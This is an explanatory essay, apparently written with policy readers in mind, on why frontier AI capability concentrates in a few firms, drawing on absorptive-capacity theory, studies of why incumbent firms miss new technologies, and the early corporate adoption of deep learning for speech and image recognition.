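# Why frontier AI capability concentrates in a few firms, and what that means for oversight

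## What does it take for a firm to use research done elsewhere?

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Only a few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build models at or near this level, and they are called frontier developers. Training their models takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, known as training compute. Competition authorities and governments without a frontier developer of their own want to know why there are so few. So do legislators worried about dangerous AI, who must decide whether to write rules for these few firms or for everyone.

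Secrecy does not fully explain why so few firms have leading AI systems, because much of the science was public. The researchers whose 2012 image-recognition result set off the boom in deep learning (training networks with many layers of simple computing units on large amounts of data) published their method. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design used in today's language models, in 2017. Any company could download these papers, and many had the money and motive to act on them, but very few ended up with a leading system.

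One possible reason frontier AI capability concentrates in a few firms is that a firm can use outside research only if it has already done related research itself. This idea comes from the economics of innovation and is more than thirty years old. The main rival explanations are that computing power decides who leads, regardless of what a firm knows, and that established firms tend to fail when the technology changes.

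### Absorptive capacity

For a long time, most economists would have expected published research to spread easily. *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy* (Leahy and Neary, 2007) traces this view to work by Nelson in 1959 and Arrow in 1962, which held that information is almost impossible to own and costs nothing to acquire. On this view, the problem with research was spillovers, the knowledge that one organisation produces and others can use without paying for it. Firms would do too little research if their rivals could get the benefit for free.

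In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) disputed the idea that a firm can use outside research at no cost. They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it commercially, and argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects.

Even recognising the value of outside research is apparently hard. London Business School's *Academia and industry advancing science and technology together* describes a study by the researcher Michaël Bikard, who identified 39 occasions on which a team in industry and a team in academia had made the same discovery. The resulting papers should have been about equally useful to an inventor, but inventors were 23% less likely to cite the academic one. The sample is small and a citation is not quite the same as use, but it is hard to think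 of a better way to control for the content of a discovery.

Cohen and Levinthal draw on psychology to explain how firms assimilate outside research. Students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they better understood the programming concepts. In a firm, the person who understands a paper is often not the person who has to use it. A "gatekeeper" on the staff can follow the outside literature and translate it for colleagues, but those colleagues need enough background to understand the translation. When a field moves fast and nobody knows which part of the firm will need the next result, Cohen and Levinthal think a single gatekeeper works badly and a firm should expose many of its people to outside work.

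To apply a discovery commercially, a firm then needs working links between research, design, manufacturing and marketing. One way incumbents (firms already established in a market when a new technology arrives) fail is by understanding a discovery but lacking these links. People within a firm also communicate well when they share a specialised language, but if they share too much of it, they stop taking in ideas from outside.

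Cohen and Levinthal's idea of "lockout" is the part of their theory that bears most directly on AI. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in, however valuable the field becomes. One reason is that knowledge builds on earlier knowledge, so a firm that skipped the early years has to spend more to reach the same level later. The other is that the firm can't tell which early results matter. Early results in a new field usually look unimpressive to outsiders, and it takes some expertise to see that a modest improvement on an obscure test is important. Without that expertise, the firm keeps its low opinion of the field and so sees no reason to acquire the expertise. On this account, a company with no neural-network researchers in the early 2010s could have read the published results and, reasonably given what it knew, done nothing.

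### A model of two firms

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, had already put the idea into a model in which research has two products, new knowledge and the ability to learn from others. In simplified notation:

z = M + g(S·R + T)

Here z is the knowledge a firm gains, M is its own research, R is its rivals' research, S is the spillover rate (the share of rivals' research that leaks out) and T is public science (research from universities and government laboratories). The firm's absorptive capacity, g, is the fraction of available outside knowledge that it takes in. The important assumption is that g rises with M.

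This example uses invented numbers to compare two firms before and after public science doubles, assuming that rivals do no research (R = 0).

| | Own research (M) | Fraction absorbed (g) | Knowledge gained when T = 100 | Knowledge gained when T = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 10 | 0.5 | 60 | 110 |
| Firm B | 2 | 0.1 | 12 | 22 |
| Gap | 8 | | 48 | 88 |

The gap between the firms grows from 48 to 88 even though both gain from the extra science and nobody hides anything, so open publication can increase inequality between firms. If absorbing research took no effort, with g = 1 for both, firm A would have 110 and firm B 102 when T = 100, and the gap would stay at 8 however much anyone published.

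Whether the doubling increases inequality depends on the measure, though. Firm A has five times as much knowledge as firm B both before and after the doubling. The absolute gap grows whenever A absorbs a larger fraction than B, but the ratio grows only if A's lead in absorption is proportionally larger than its lead in own research. With g = 0.3 for firm A, for instance, the gap still grows, from 28 to 48, while the ratio falls slightly. Which measure matters depends on what it takes to build a frontier system. If it takes some minimum amount of knowledge, say z = 100, then absolute amounts matter. In the original example, firm A reaches that minimum when T is 180, and firm B reaches it only when T is 980.

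The widening gap follows from assuming that the fraction of outside research a firm absorbs depends only on the firm's own research. Leahy and Neary find this unsatisfactory because it means that a firm absorbs the same share of outside research however much there is. A team that can absorb half of a hundred papers presumably can't absorb half of ten thousand. Leahy and Neary discuss an alternative from Kamien and Zang, in which the fraction shrinks as outside research grows relative to the firm's own. If we replace rivals' research with public science in that formula, set the difficulty of absorption to one half, and keep the table's values of M and T, the gap is about 17 and rises to about 20 when public science doubles. The gap still widens, but much less than under the original assumption.

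Leahy and Neary also object that, in the 1989 model, a firm's own research becomes ever more helpful to absorption as outside knowledge gets harder to absorb. This is plausible up to a point, but when absorption is nearly impossible, the firm's own research cannot help much either. For AI, a more obvious problem is that the equation leaves out computing power. A firm could absorb all published research and still have no chips to train a model on.

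The gap also measures what firm B would gain by catching up. Eight more units of research would bring it 48 more units of knowledge when T = 100, or six per unit, and 88 when T = 200, or eleven per unit. A firm's own research yields more when there is more outside knowledge to absorb. This is why Cohen and Levinthal could show that spillovers may encourage research, although economists had seen them as a deterrent. Lockout is one possible reason firm B still doesn't invest. *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, by Aghion and Jaravel, gives a related reason for countries: where absorptive capacity is low enough, more outside knowledge may not strengthen the private incentive to build that capacity, and laggards fall further behind. For this to happen in the equation, g would have to be nearly flat at low levels of research, so that a little research adds hardly any ability to absorb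 outside knowledge.

Cohen and Levinthal tested their theory on 1,719 business units in 318 American manufacturing firms. They compared research spending from 1975 to 1977 with a survey in which research managers rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant eleven scientific fields were to technical progress in their line of business. They could not observe absorptive capacity directly. They reasoned that if firms do research partly to learn, useful outside knowledge should lead them to spend more on research where learning is harder. They expected basic science to be harder to learn from because it isn't tailored to a firm's needs. The results broadly agreed with their reasoning. In one estimate, a rating one point higher for a basic science was associated with research spending higher by about 0.19% of sales, while the figure for an applied science was slightly negative.

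Computer science was the exception, an applied field that looked more like a basic one, and Cohen and Levinthal suggested that its rapid pace made it expensive to keep up with. In chemicals and electrical equipment, more spillovers went with more research. All this is decent evidence that firms spend money as if learning mattered, but not that the firms that spent more learned more.

### Tacit knowledge and hiring

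Published papers leave out much of what a firm needs to know. This is tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down and passes mainly between people who work together. *Is Science a Public Good?* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives the example of the chef Thomas Keller, who published the recipes of his restaurant, the French Laundry, and stayed in business. In training a large neural network, the equivalent might be knowing which settings to try first or what a training run looks like shortly before it goes wrong.

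In the 1910s the chemical company DuPont tried repeatedly to start producing viscose rayon, an artificial silk, from British patents. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2019) recount in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* that DuPont lacked the scientific ability to understand the patents and the know-how to use them. Although it had plenty of money and the full written description, DuPont got production going only through a joint venture with Samuel Courtauld & Company, a British firm whose people already had the manufacturing expertise.

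If the knowledge is in people, firms can absorb it by hiring them, and there is fairly strong evidence that they absorb science this way. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) studied US listed companies between 1980 and 2015 and distinguished between the papers, trained researchers and patents that universities produce. A technological breakthrough can stimulate both university science and corporate research, which makes it hard to tell whether one causes the other. So the researchers used changes in federal research budgets caused by the political make-up of congressional subcommittees, and traced these changes to the fields each company worked in.

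More papers in a company's fields had little effect on its research, but more people with relevant PhDs increased it. A one-standard-deviation increase in relevant PhD dissertations raised a company's patents by about 53% and its scientific publications by about 22%. The same increase in relevant university patents cut company patents by about 51%, perhaps because start-ups used the university inventions to compete.

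The sample consists of established firms, so the result may not carry over to start-ups. AI may also be unusual. Arora and colleagues list it as an exception to large firms' general retreat from research, noting that companies' share of papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading venue, rose from 10% in 2004 to 30% in 2016. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) also found that firms were withdrawing from research in general while increasing their presence in AI. Firms may have expanded their AI research because they found papers alone insufficient, but they may also simply have had money to spend on a promising field.

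Cohen and Levinthal are sceptical about how much hiring can help a firm use outside research. A newcomer brings tacit knowledge of the field but not of the firm's routines, its particular needs, or who knows what within it. They cite research that found considerable delays before new technical staff became integrated. They also quote a defence of AT&T's decision to keep Bell Labs in-house, which argued that its researchers had to understand the telephone system's problems as well as the state of the art. This is presumably less of a problem for a new company, which has few established routines to learn.

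### Leaders, Absorbers and Followers

Firms also run laboratories for reasons other than absorbing outside research. *The Rise of Absorptive Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) uses machine learning to sort American firms from 1945 to 1980, a period often called the golden age of corporate research, into three groups. Leaders, a small fraction of the total, did research at the scientific frontier in the hope of breakthrough inventions. Absorbers did research mainly to take in discoveries made elsewhere and turn them into their own inventions. Followers typically made incremental improvements using older science.

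Leaders were more likely to be at the technological frontier. They also had greater market power and benefited from government procurement contracts. These advantages help firms pay for research and keep the returns from it, and other work suggests that both matter a good deal. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, examined 800,000 corporate publications and found that firms do more research when it feeds their own inventions and less when rivals use it.

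The corporate laboratories that absorbed outside research then declined. According to Arora and colleagues, universities and start-ups began to commercialise academic discoveries themselves, so established firms had less need of laboratories to digest the science. Figures that Arora and colleagues assembled in 2019 show that research, as distinct from development, fell from about 30% of American business R&D in 1985 to below 20% in 2015. DuPont's central laboratory, which in the 1960s published more articles in the main American chemistry journal than MIT and Caltech combined, closed in 2016. Only a small group of leading firms kept investing in basic science.

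Ashish Arora gave further reasons for the retreat in an interview for *The New Architecture of American Innovation*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. They included global competition, which made it easier for discoveries to leak to rivals, and weaker government procurement in some sectors. He thinks most firms acted rationally in pulling back. But he also thinks, in line with the lockout argument, that incumbents without their own research lose the capacity to judge promising technologies early.

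It is unclear how much corporate research was ever meant to help firms absorb science done elsewhere. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, point out that American companies began doing research when American universities were behind the world frontier, so there was little good science nearby to absorb. The early laboratories may have been absorbing European science, but the finding suggests that some firms did research because nobody else was producing what they needed.

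The two motives have different implications for who can join the AI frontier. If today's frontier developers resemble the Absorbers, their prior research enabled them to enter, and other firms could in principle do the same by starting early enough. If they resemble the Leaders, money and market position may have come first and funded research that produced absorptive capacity as a by-product. A count of each firm's past papers would look much the same in both cases.

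### What would count against the theory

The main criticism of absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to use outside research, is that researchers rarely measure it directly. They very often use research spending instead. But research spending also produces inventions directly, it tends to be higher in rich firms, and in AI a good part of it pays for computing. Prior research and computing power therefore explain a correlation between spending and success equally well.

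The concept of absorptive capacity can also become circular. If one infers that a firm had it because the firm used outside research successfully, it cannot then explain that success. *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity*, a survey of the literature twenty years after the 1990 paper, found that researchers had concentrated on tangible outcomes and relatively neglected how a firm's organisation and individual members produce the capacity. The circularity also makes it hard to interpret the finding that papers alone barely affect corporate research. Arora and colleagues take it as a sign that incumbents have only a limited ability to absorb abstract ideas. They may well be right, but a strong response to papers would also have been credited to absorptive capacity, and a sceptic could say that most of the papers were not very useful.

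Not all the evidence suggests that a firm needs to do its own research. Audretsch et al. found in *The role of firm capabilities and industry in the knowledge spillover* that firms need substantial internal capabilities to use knowledge from other industries. But in regions where knowledge from their own industry circulates freely, firms may become more innovative with minimal research of their own. An AI company in a region with many other AI developers might be in that position.

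A test that avoids this circularity would measure a firm's research before the breakthrough in question, for example by counting employees who had already published in the field, and compare firms with similar access to money and computing power. The theory predicts that firms with more prior research will adopt the new method sooner and get further with it. It would count against the theory if firms with no such research reached the frontier soon after acquiring enough chips, or if prior research no longer predicted either outcome after controlling for training compute.

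Hiring makes the theory hard to test. If a new company recruited twenty experienced researchers and caught up within two years, that would count against the claim that a firm must build absorptive capacity slowly and in-house, and in favour of the claim that knowledge moves when people do. Anyone testing the theory has to choose between these versions beforehand, because if they count the recruits' past work as the firm's own prior research whenever the firm succeeds, no result could count against the theory.

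## Why do successful firms miss new technologies they could afford?

Established firms often lose to newcomers when technology changes, sometimes over inventions from their own laboratories. This is surprising if prior research helps a firm use outside discoveries, because established firms have usually done more research in their field than anyone else and can afford to do more. In the mid-1950s, engineers at the electronics company RCA built a prototype portable transistor radio, but RCA saw little reason to pursue what looked like an inferior technology. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) recounts how Sony, then a small and fairly new company, used such radios to enter the American market. RCA had great difficulty matching Sony's radios, even though Sony made them for years with technology licensed from RCA.

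Researchers explain failures like this in several ways, and Langlois (1995), in *Cognition and Capabilities*, found little consensus despite an enormous literature. Roughly, they disagree about whether incumbents are unable to adapt or have good reasons not to.

### Obsolete skills

Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson argued in 1986 that some new technologies make a firm's existing skills obsolete. They called a change competence-destroying if it requires new skills and knowledge, and competence-enhancing if it builds on what firms already know. To borrow an example from Henderson and Clark, a ceiling fan maker that improves its blades uses skills it already has. If its customers switch to central air conditioning, it needs people who understand compressors and refrigerants, and its experience with fans gives it little advantage over a new company.

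Tushman and Anderson studied airlines, cement and minicomputers. *Dynamic Commercialization Strategies for Disruptive Technologies* (Marx, Gans and Hsu, 2013) summarises this and later work as finding that newcomers are more likely to start competence-destroying changes, while incumbents tend to start competence-enhancing ones. Tushman and Anderson's evidence on competence-destroying changes comes from only two of their three industries, because the airlines had none, according to AcaWiki's summary of their 1986 paper, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*. The classification can also become circular, as absorptive capacity can, if researchers decide that a technology destroyed the incumbents' competence partly because the incumbents failed.

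### Familiar parts in a new arrangement

Now suppose the ceiling-fan company faces competition from a small portable fan. The motor, blades and controls are much the same, but they fit together differently. Henderson and Clark call this kind of change an architectural innovation. The company's knowledge of the parts is still useful, but some of what it believes about how they interact is now wrong, and it may take a long time to notice.

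Firms can miss a new arrangement of a product's parts because their knowledge of the old one tends to become habit. When a technology is young, firms try many designs. Once an industry settles on one, they stop asking how the parts should fit together and concentrate on improving each part. The fan company's motor and blade groups meet every week because those parts affect each other. The people who design the controls learn to pay attention to the motor's power and ignore what it is made of. Engineers who want a quieter fan look first at the motor and its housing. These habits save time, but when the arrangement changes, the same groups keep meeting and may discuss the wrong things. The problem is easier to notice with central air conditioning, because everyone can see that the old knowledge is inadequate.

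Henderson and Clark tested the idea on photolithographic aligners, the machines that shine light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer to make computer chips. They collected research costs and sales for every product development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986, and interviewed more than a hundred people. The basic technology hardly changed, but the industry went through four waves of architectural innovation, and a new entrant took the lead each time. Canon made 67% of sales of the second generation of machines over the period, Perkin-Elmer 78% of the third, and GCA 55% of the fourth. Nikon then took 70% of the fifth, and GCA only 12%. In nearly every case, the old leader had invested heavily in the next generation.

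A firm can invest in a new technology and still misunderstand what it requires, as Kasper Instruments did. In 1973 Kasper supplied about half the market for contact aligners, in which the mask touches the wafer. That year it introduced the first machine that could also hold the two slightly apart, which reduces damage. Kasper treated this as a routine extension of its product line and only slightly modified the mechanism that set the gap. The mechanism's accuracy had hardly mattered in a contact aligner, but it mattered a great deal when the mask and wafer were held apart, and it depended on how the mechanism fitted in with the rest of the machine.

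When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed much of the trouble on errors in processing the wafers, which it believed had caused most problems with its older machines. Canon then released a much better aligner of the new type. A team at Kasper judged Canon's machine by the criteria they used for their own, overlooked the redesigned gap mechanism and called the machine "merely a copy". Kasper left the industry in 1981.

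GCA at first made the same mistake about Nikon's machine. Even after it recognised the threat, it struggled to respond because it had organised its engineers by component, and few of them were responsible for how the components worked together.

People told these stories years afterwards, and Kasper also had trouble with high-volume manufacturing and rapid changes of management. But a lack of money or interest doesn't explain why skilled engineers would examine a superior machine and conclude it was a copy. Henderson's later work on the same industry supports this point. According to AcaWiki's *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*, she found that incumbents invested more than entrants in innovations that were incremental in economic terms, yet got much less from their investment.

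### Customers who want something else

Incumbents can also understand a technology and still turn it down because their customers don't want it. Christensen and Bower (1996), in *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*, developed this explanation from the disk-drive industry. Minicomputer manufacturers, the established customers, rejected early 5.25-inch drives because they were expensive and had less capacity and slower access than the existing 8-inch drives. The smaller drives were used elsewhere, improved, and eventually took over the market.

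Christensen called such technologies disruptive. They start out worse by the measures mainstream customers care about, but improve quickly. Firms fund projects that their best customers will pay for, so they pass over a disruptive technology even if their own engineers have it working. Each decision is sensible, but together they leave the firm without a product when customers switch to the new technology.

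The evidence for the theory of disruptive innovation is weaker than its fame suggests. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* breaks the theory into four elements: incumbents keep improving their products, the products overshoot what customers need, a disruptive technology appears that incumbents could respond to, and they flounder anyway. Cases with all four seem to be rare, and few researchers have tested the theory quantitatively.

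Established firms usually defend themselves by buying the newcomers, or by setting up a separate unit free of the old customers' demands and later merging it into the main business. Gans (2016) argues in *The Other Disruption* that this is harder than it sounds. He distinguishes disruption caused by customers' demands from disruption caused by a new product architecture. On Henderson and Clark's account, a separate unit would help with the demands of old customers, but merging it into the main business would bring back the old channels of communication.

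### Beliefs about how money is made

Polaroid, the leader in instant photography, had the technical skill to make digital cameras. In *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (2000), Tripsas and Gavetti trace its failure to what senior managers believed about the business. According to Davies's MIT lecture *Technology & Strategy*, which draws on their study, Polaroid's sales grew by 23% a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s. Most of the profit came from film. Managers compared selling cameras to selling razors in order to sell blades, and one said "we make money with the film".

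According to Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, Polaroid's digital imaging group wanted to make digital cameras even though they use no film, but senior managers overruled the group. It had to work on a digital X-ray machine instead, which flopped. Polaroid declared bankruptcy in 2001.

It is hard to separate mistaken beliefs from ordinary self-interest. The managers were right that digital cameras would not generate film sales, but they presumably made the mistake of thinking that refusing to make the cameras would preserve the film business. People also tend to explain famous failures with simple stories. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova, 2023) re-examines the best-known story, in which Kodak supposedly underestimated the chance of technological change and invested too little.

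### What an incumbent stands to gain or lose

In the explanations so far, incumbents lack the right knowledge, customers or beliefs. Economists have a simpler explanation, that a new product takes sales from the firm's old one. This applies even if managers understand everything. Kenneth Arrow described this replacement effect in 1962. A monopolist that innovates partly replaces its own profit, so it has less reason to innovate. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that the monopolist also has more to lose if a rival innovates first.

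Suppose an incumbent earns 100 a year from its existing product and would earn 130 if it were the only seller of a new one. If an outsider introduced the new product instead, the outsider would earn 50 and the incumbent 40. Developing the product costs either firm the equivalent of 40 a year. The incumbent's gain from innovating, before development costs, depends on what it expects rivals to do.

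| Expectation about rivals | Incumbent's profit if it innovates | Incumbent's profit if it doesn't | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival will enter | 130 | 100 | 30 |
| A rival will enter only if the incumbent doesn't innovate | 130 | 40 | 90 |
| A rival will enter either way | 60 | 40 | 20 |

Suppose a new technology costs 40 and would raise an incumbent's profit from 100 to 130. Arrow argued that an incumbent that expects no rival won't invest, because it would pay 40 to gain 30, while an outsider with no existing profit to lose would gain 50 and go ahead. Gilbert and Newbery considered an incumbent that can keep the rival out by moving first. It would earn 130 instead of the 40 it would earn alongside the rival, a gain of 90, so it would outbid the outsider. Their argument works because one firm selling alone earns more (130) than the two would earn between them (90).

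The last row extends the example. If the science is public and several firms could use it, moving first may not keep anyone out. In that case, the incumbent gains only 20 and is again reluctant to innovate.

The incumbent may also be unsure whether a rival is coming. Say it puts the probability at q, and innovating would keep the rival out. Its expected profit without innovating is 100(1 − q) + 40q, so its gain is

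130 − (100 − 60q) = 30 + 60q

which exceeds the cost of 40 only if q is above one in six. Two firms with identical finances would therefore decide differently if one put the chance of a serious rival at 10% and the other at 30%. Incentives thus depend partly on knowledge. A firm that can't see why a new product is promising will put q too low, and will then have what looks like a sound financial reason for doing nothing.

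Other work suggests that incumbents should often act sooner than they would like. In *Disruptive Technologies*, Nault and Vandenbosch (2000) describe incumbents protecting their position by launching a new product early, possibly at a loss. In the *Disruptive Timing* model, a newcomer can time its entry so that the incumbent responds late or not at all.

IBM in the 1960s is a good example of the replacement effect. Its System/360 computers, introduced in 1964, were a great success, and annual earnings rose from $431 million to $934 million in five years. But they also made obsolete nearly all the IBM machines customers already had. According to *Captured Innovation* (Showalter and Edelson, 2025), IBM's president, Thomas Watson Jr., then made it a policy never to announce a new technology that would take up more than 25% of production. IBM's researchers kept proposing new software, but for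 years the company refused to turn it into products. Showalter and Edelson argue that dominant technology firms generally keep inventing but hold their inventions back or tie them to the old product. Their three case studies can't show how common this is.

### Measuring the forces in disk drives

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, compared these incentives in the disk-drive industry, which had inspired Christensen. According to Igami's 2013 working paper, which uses annual trade reports covering the world's manufacturers, only about half of incumbents ever adopted the new size across four changes in disk size, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants.

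Igami focused on the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. He estimated how readily buyers would substitute one size for the other, and how firms' earnings varied with the number of competitors. He then estimated the adoption costs that would best explain when firms adopted the new size, entered the market or left it. He used these estimates to simulate the industry with one force removed at a time. In the working paper, he measures the gap between entrants and incumbents as the difference in the percentage of each that had adopted the new size, averaged over the first half of the period.

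| Simulation | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All forces present | 10.3 |
| Incumbents ignore lost sales of old drives | 5.3 |
| No firm tries to get in ahead of rivals | 16.5 |
| Incumbents and entrants face the same costs | 51.7 |

Concern about lost sales of old drives therefore accounts for about half of the gap, or at least 57% in the published version. Incumbents also had a strong wish to get in ahead of rivals, and would have been even slower without it. Their estimated costs were much lower than entrants', 1.99 against 4.60, whereas firms too rigid to adapt would be expected to have higher costs. Igami suggests that a substantial part of what others took for organisational inertia may have been a reasonable reluctance to compete with their own products.

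This is probably the best quantitative evidence on the question, but it isn't conclusive. The entrants' cost includes the cost of entering the industry. Igami subtracts the 4.00 that a firm could recover by leaving, which puts the entrants' cost of the innovation itself at perhaps 0.60, well below the incumbents' 1.99. On that reading, entrants were better at innovating. He could not calculate standard errors for these costs, so it is hard to know how precise they are.

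Disk-drive makers also broadly knew which standards were coming, and Igami takes that knowledge as given. We can therefore learn little from his estimates about a firm that, like Kasper, fails to recognise a better machine in front of it. AI had no agreed roadmap in the early 2010s, so this kind of failure is more plausible there than in disk drives.

### Assets that keep their value

David Teece's 1986 work on who profits from innovation helps explain why some incumbents survive even when their technical skills become obsolete. To profit from an invention, a firm usually also needs complementary assets, such as data centres, distribution or customers. If an incumbent already has these and a newcomer would have to build them, the incumbent can be behind in technology and still do well.

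*Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (Tripsas, 1997) follows the makers of typesetting machines from 1886 to 1990, through several radical changes in technology. Tripsas attributes the success or failure of incumbents and entrants to the balance between their investment, their technical ability and their specialised complementary assets (those that are useful mainly for a particular kind of product). Incumbents spent money on the new machines, so lack of investment doesn't explain their failures. They often built worse machines than the entrants did, but they could survive this if their other assets kept their value. The right to a popular typeface would be such an asset, since a publisher who has used it for decades will want it on any new machine.

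The protection lasts only if the new technology still needs the old asset. Polaroid's film business was of little use for selling digital cameras.

Incumbents can also get a new technology by making a deal with the newcomer, although they may not want to at first. When Qualcomm developed a new way to carry mobile phone calls, a Stanford professor declared that it would violate the laws of physics. Qualcomm gave up on licensing and made its own handsets and base stations to prove that the method worked. It later sold those businesses to Kyocera and Ericsson and went back to licensing.

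Marx and colleagues studied all the companies that entered automatic speech recognition between 1952 and 2010. Entrants with disruptive technologies were more likely than others to compete with incumbents first and cooperate with them later. In their model, cooperation becomes attractive once the technology has been shown to work and is cheaper to integrate. An incumbent can therefore miss a technology for years and still keep its place in the market, though it has to share the profits.

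### When prior knowledge misleads

Cohen and Levinthal's theory seems to conflict with Henderson and Clark's. Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm needs prior knowledge to recognise what is valuable in outside work. Kasper had plenty of that knowledge. Its designers were skilled and imaginative, and in five years they had reduced the smallest pattern their machines could print from fifteen microns to five. Kasper had high absorptive capacity by any ordinary measure, yet it drew on that knowledge and concluded that Canon had copied its machine.

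The two theories are compatible if prior knowledge helps a firm learn about technologies close to what it already knows but can blind it to distant ones. The worst case may be a technology that seems close to what the firm knows but isn't. A company that knew nothing about aligners could not have judged Canon's machine either, but it would have recognised its own ignorance. Cohen and Levinthal allow for some of this when they warn that people who share too much specialised language stop taking in outside ideas. Their 1989 equation doesn't, because it assumes that all of a firm's own research increases the fraction of outside knowledge it absorbs. A more realistic version would let research on the old approach reduce that fraction in some cases.

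Later researchers have tried to combine the two ideas. *Organisational Responses to Discontinuous Innovation*, a 2004 paper, builds partly on Cohen and Levinthal to explain how some incumbents survive radical and architectural change. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access* compares two upheavals in anticancer drug discovery and argues that explaining the results requires knowing who could get the new skills, as well as whether the incumbents' old ones became obsolete. An incumbent with obsolete skills might still win if it could hire the right people more easily than a start-up could.

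A count of a firm's past AI research could therefore mislead. Suppose one company has a hundred experts in hand-written rules and another has five neural-network researchers. The first has more absorptive capacity if all AI research counts as relevant, but the second has more if only closely related research counts. As with hired researchers, a fair test requires deciding in advance what counts.

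Danneels (2004) points out that a technology may be disruptive for one incumbent and an ordinary improvement for another. Deep learning, for example, might threaten one company's main product and improve another's. Most of the predictions below therefore depend on the firm's existing business as well as its age.

| Explanation | Who should have won in deep learning | What would count against it |
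|---|---|---|
| Absorptive capacity | Firms with earlier research on neural networks, whether old or new | Firms without such research or researchers caught up as soon as they had enough chips |
| Competence-destroying change | Newcomers, if neural networks made older AI skills obsolete | Firms with large teams trained in the older methods led the change |
| Architectural innovation | Newcomers organised around the new kind of system | Incumbents quickly built equally good systems without reorganising |
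| Dependence on customers | Firms serving users who would accept a product that was worse at first | Incumbents funded it heavily before their main customers wanted it |
| Managers' beliefs | Firms whose managers could see how it would make money | Firms with a conflicting view of the business adopted it just as fast |
| Replacement effect | Firms with no existing profits for it to displace | Firms with the most profit at risk released products first |
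| Gilbert and Newbery's reply | Incumbents that saw rivals coming and could keep them out by moving first | Incumbents saw the threat, could have blocked it and still waited |
| Complementary assets | Incumbents with data centres, distribution and customers, or newcomers that made deals with them | Newcomers won without such assets or access to anyone else's |

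## Which firms took up deep learning first, and why?

The first companies to adopt deep learning were large and established, and they used it for speech recognition about three years before it transformed image recognition. Neural networks were then out of fashion, and many researchers had moved to support vector machines, a mathematically tidier method. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes a 2008 Princeton AI course that made neural networks seem like a backwater. Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, had kept working on them.

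### Speech recognition, 2009 to 2012

In 2009 two graduate students at Toronto showed that a neural network with many layers made a speech recogniser more accurate. They interned at IBM and Microsoft, and a third student took the system to Google. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), a review of deep learning methods, quotes a 2018 interview in which Hinton recalled these events and said that the speech laboratories of all three companies switched to neural networks over the next few years.

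Li Deng, a speech researcher at Microsoft, writes in *Deep Learning from Speech Analysis/Recognition to Language/Multimodal Processing* (2014) that his group had spent years modelling how the vocal tract produces speech before Geoffrey Hinton came to Microsoft in 2009. The models were accurate, but recognising whole sentences with them took so much computing that Microsoft couldn't ship them.

A speech recogniser of that period cut the audio into very short slices and estimated which speech sound each slice belonged to. A separate program, the decoder, then worked out the most likely sequence of words. The neural network took over the estimating, and the decoder stayed the same.

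Deng calls the shortcuts that made this work "kluges". The network didn't model how one slice of sound leads into the next, but used a wider window of audio to compensate. It went straight from sound to speech without modelling how a speaker produces the sound. Because nobody knew how to train such a deep network from scratch, the researchers first set its connections one layer at a time. An expert on the physics of speech could easily have dismissed these shortcuts, much as Kasper's engineers dismissed Canon's aligner. Deng's group tried them partly because their own more principled approach had stalled.

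In 2010 Microsoft scaled the method up for voice search. The early networks chose among 100 to 200 speech sounds, while the new ones took neighbouring sounds into account and chose among 1,000 to 30,000. According to Deng, the team initially wanted to preserve Microsoft's huge investment in its decoder software. He also credits the industry's practical knowledge of how to run large networks efficiently and which shortcuts to take, which the Toronto students presumably didn't have. The table shows Deng's reported error rates for the older method and for neural networks.

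| Test | Hours of training speech | Older method | Neural network | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single speech sounds | 3 | 24.8% | 23.0% | 7% |
| Voice search | 24–48 | 36.2% | 30.1% | 17% |
| Telephone conversation | 309 | 23.6% | 15.8% | 33% |
| Telephone conversation | 2,000 | 21.7% | 14.6% | 33% |

The improvement was smallest where there was the least training speech, so companies with large collections of recordings may have had more to gain. But the tests differ in other ways, and going from 309 to 2,000 hours didn't increase the relative improvement.

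These results help explain why established firms moved quickly. Their customers already wanted fewer errors, and the network fitted into their existing systems. In Henderson and Clark's terms, the network changed one part without changing how the parts fitted together, so there was little reason to expect established firms to struggle. Some expertise did become obsolete. Deng's team found that networks worked better on nearly raw sound than on the hand-designed features that had dominated the field since 1982. But speech experts made this discovery, and they kept their jobs.

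Deng had an obvious interest in presenting Microsoft favorably, but there is little doubt about the timing. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) also places the change of mind among speech researchers between 2009 and early 2012.

### AlexNet and the auction

Most people outside speech recognition noticed deep learning only in 2012. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Princeton and then Stanford, had led the creation of ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs, and ran an annual contest using part of it. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011 with only small improvements. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network called AlexNet. Its top five guesses included the right label 85% of the time, ten percentage points better than the previous winner.

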